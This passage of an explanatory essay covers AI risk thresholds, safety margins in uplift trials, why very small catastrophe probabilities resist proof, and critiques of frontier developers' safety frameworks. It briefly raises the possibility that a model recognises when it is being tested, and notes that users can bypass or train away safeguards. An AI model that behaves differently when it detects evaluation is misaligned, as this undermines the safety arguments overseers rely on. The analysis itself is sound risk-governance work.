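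The main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are poor, and a threshold also gives developers a reason to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each estimate one stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. This would make it harder for one person to steer the result, but errors in the same direction multiply. If each of five assessors gives a probability half as high as it should be, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

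For these reasons they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A developer could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax by its own risk estimates if it had good reason to distrust those estimates or thought the capability very beneficial. This flexibility is reasonable while estimates are so weak, but it brings back some of the discretion that a limit set in advance was meant to remove. Developers could reduce that problem by publishing the estimate and their reason for overriding it.

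Capability thresholds also need to stay connected to actual harms. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safeguards become hard to justify or adjust when a developer no longer ties them to particular accident scenarios. A model may become more dangerous if terrorists get better laboratory equipment, or less dangerous if hospitals improve their defences, without any change in its test scores. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in capability tests at all.

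### Safety margins

Because the estimates are uncertain, Raman and colleagues recommend acting well before harm becomes intolerable. They would generally set thresholds where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define loosely as more than a detectable one, instead of waiting for a "severe" one. For biological and similar weapons, a model would meet this threshold if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals.

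They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can often bypass those safeguards or remove them with further training. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert.

Developers can also allow a margin when they interpret test results. Suppose a trial measures how much an AI model improves novices' success at laboratory tasks, and the threshold is an improvement of 10 percentage points. The measured improvement is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 13. This estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues would treat this overlap as a reason to run a larger trial. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the estimate stayed at 5 points, the new interval would run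 from about 1 to 9 and the model would pass.

This rule gives developers an incentive to run large, careful trials, whereas under a rule based on the average, a dangerous model might pass a small, noisy trial. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between participants, not for the possibility that the test omits the most important tasks or that the model later becomes more capable with better tools.

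The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin for such changes and for weaknesses in tests and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave this margin out.

Nobody has a good method for deciding how large the margin should be, because risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to a model's ability. A model halfway to expert ability may add very little danger if an attack requires mastering every step, but it may already add most of the danger if most would-be attackers fail at one early step that the model helps them past. A developer therefore needs a risk model to choose a sensible margin, even though the margin exists largely because risk models are unreliable.

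### Whether anyone can show that a probability is tiny

It takes a lot of experience to confirm that a probability is low. The US aviation regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would accumulate a billion hours in about 11 years, so regulators can eventually check the actual failure rate against the limit.

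A limit on the probability of extinction cannot practically be checked by observation. If n years pass without an event, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk of extinction is under 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 years, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

Developers have to rely on arguments instead, and an argument can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much for very small probabilities. The chance of a catastrophe has two parts:

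P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument concludes that the probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance:

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The true figure is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument's estimate. Even if that estimate were one in a trillion, the true figure would still be about one in a million, because almost all the risk comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument.

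Serious mistakes occur even in careful work. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb released 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

A second argument can help if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the combined risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if there is even a one-in-10,000 chance that both depend on the same false assumption, such as the assumption that a model cannot recognise when people are testing it, the risk is about one in 10 million.

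An AI safety argument probably has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, found that it depended on an undefined idea of severe harm. If such an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,000. If the danger falls within a single year, that is ten times HSE's yearly limit for an individual.

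Under the formula, some low probabilities can still be proven, because the result also depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. Few people would expect a simple chess program to destroy humanity, even if they found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is therefore especially valuable, but developers lose this evidence as their models become more capable.

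A probability limit removes the need to agree on how bad the worst outcome would be, but people still have to agree on how likely it is when precautions fail, which is what experts disagree about most. Someone who thinks an advanced AI system would be harmless even without working safeguards needs only a modest argument for its safety, while someone who thinks it would probably be disastrous needs an almost perfect one.

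### The probabilities missing from company frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI developers mostly ignore the chance of their own mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, published the article in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. It reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025.

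None of the five stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. Collman and colleagues wanted each developer to estimate the separate chances that it would fail to anticipate, detect, or control a dangerous capability. They point out that a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may later get better performance from it with better tools or training.

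The chance of a missed capability can be enough on its own to break a strict limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, tests miss 10% of such cases, and an unguarded model with that capability has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is 1 in 5,000 a year, twice HSE's limit for an individual. Better safeguards for the dangerous models that the tests catch would not reduce this probability.

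Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unexamined, yet it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. They argue that poor understanding does not show that a risk is small. Their reasoning is sound, though Anthropic did disclose the gap.

The developers partly answer this in their frameworks. OpenAI promised to keep looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, and Google DeepMind promised to assess, where appropriate, the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. Collman and colleagues welcome both commitments but reply that looking for an unknown danger does not protect anyone until somebody finds it.

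They also believe that frontier AI development is very likely to end in disaster on the scale of extinction, which many experts would dispute, but their criticism does not depend on that belief. Although several of the frameworks have changed since their review, the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues also found risk tolerances poorly defined.

Filling this gap would not solve the problem of adding up separate risks. US rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they would combine them. The review leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable risk of extinction should, because a low risk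 of fraud or discrimination cannot compensate for it.

Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and no safety case can rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Reviewers can still use one to find weak assumptions, but a finished one may give a false sense of safety.

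Developers could reasonably object that any number they published would be mostly guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. Collman and colleagues answer that an honest estimate would include its uncertainty, and that publishing it would let other people find the mistakes. Even a wide range can be useful. If a developer could say only that its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, readers would know that it could not yet demonstrate compliance with a limit of 1 in 10,000.
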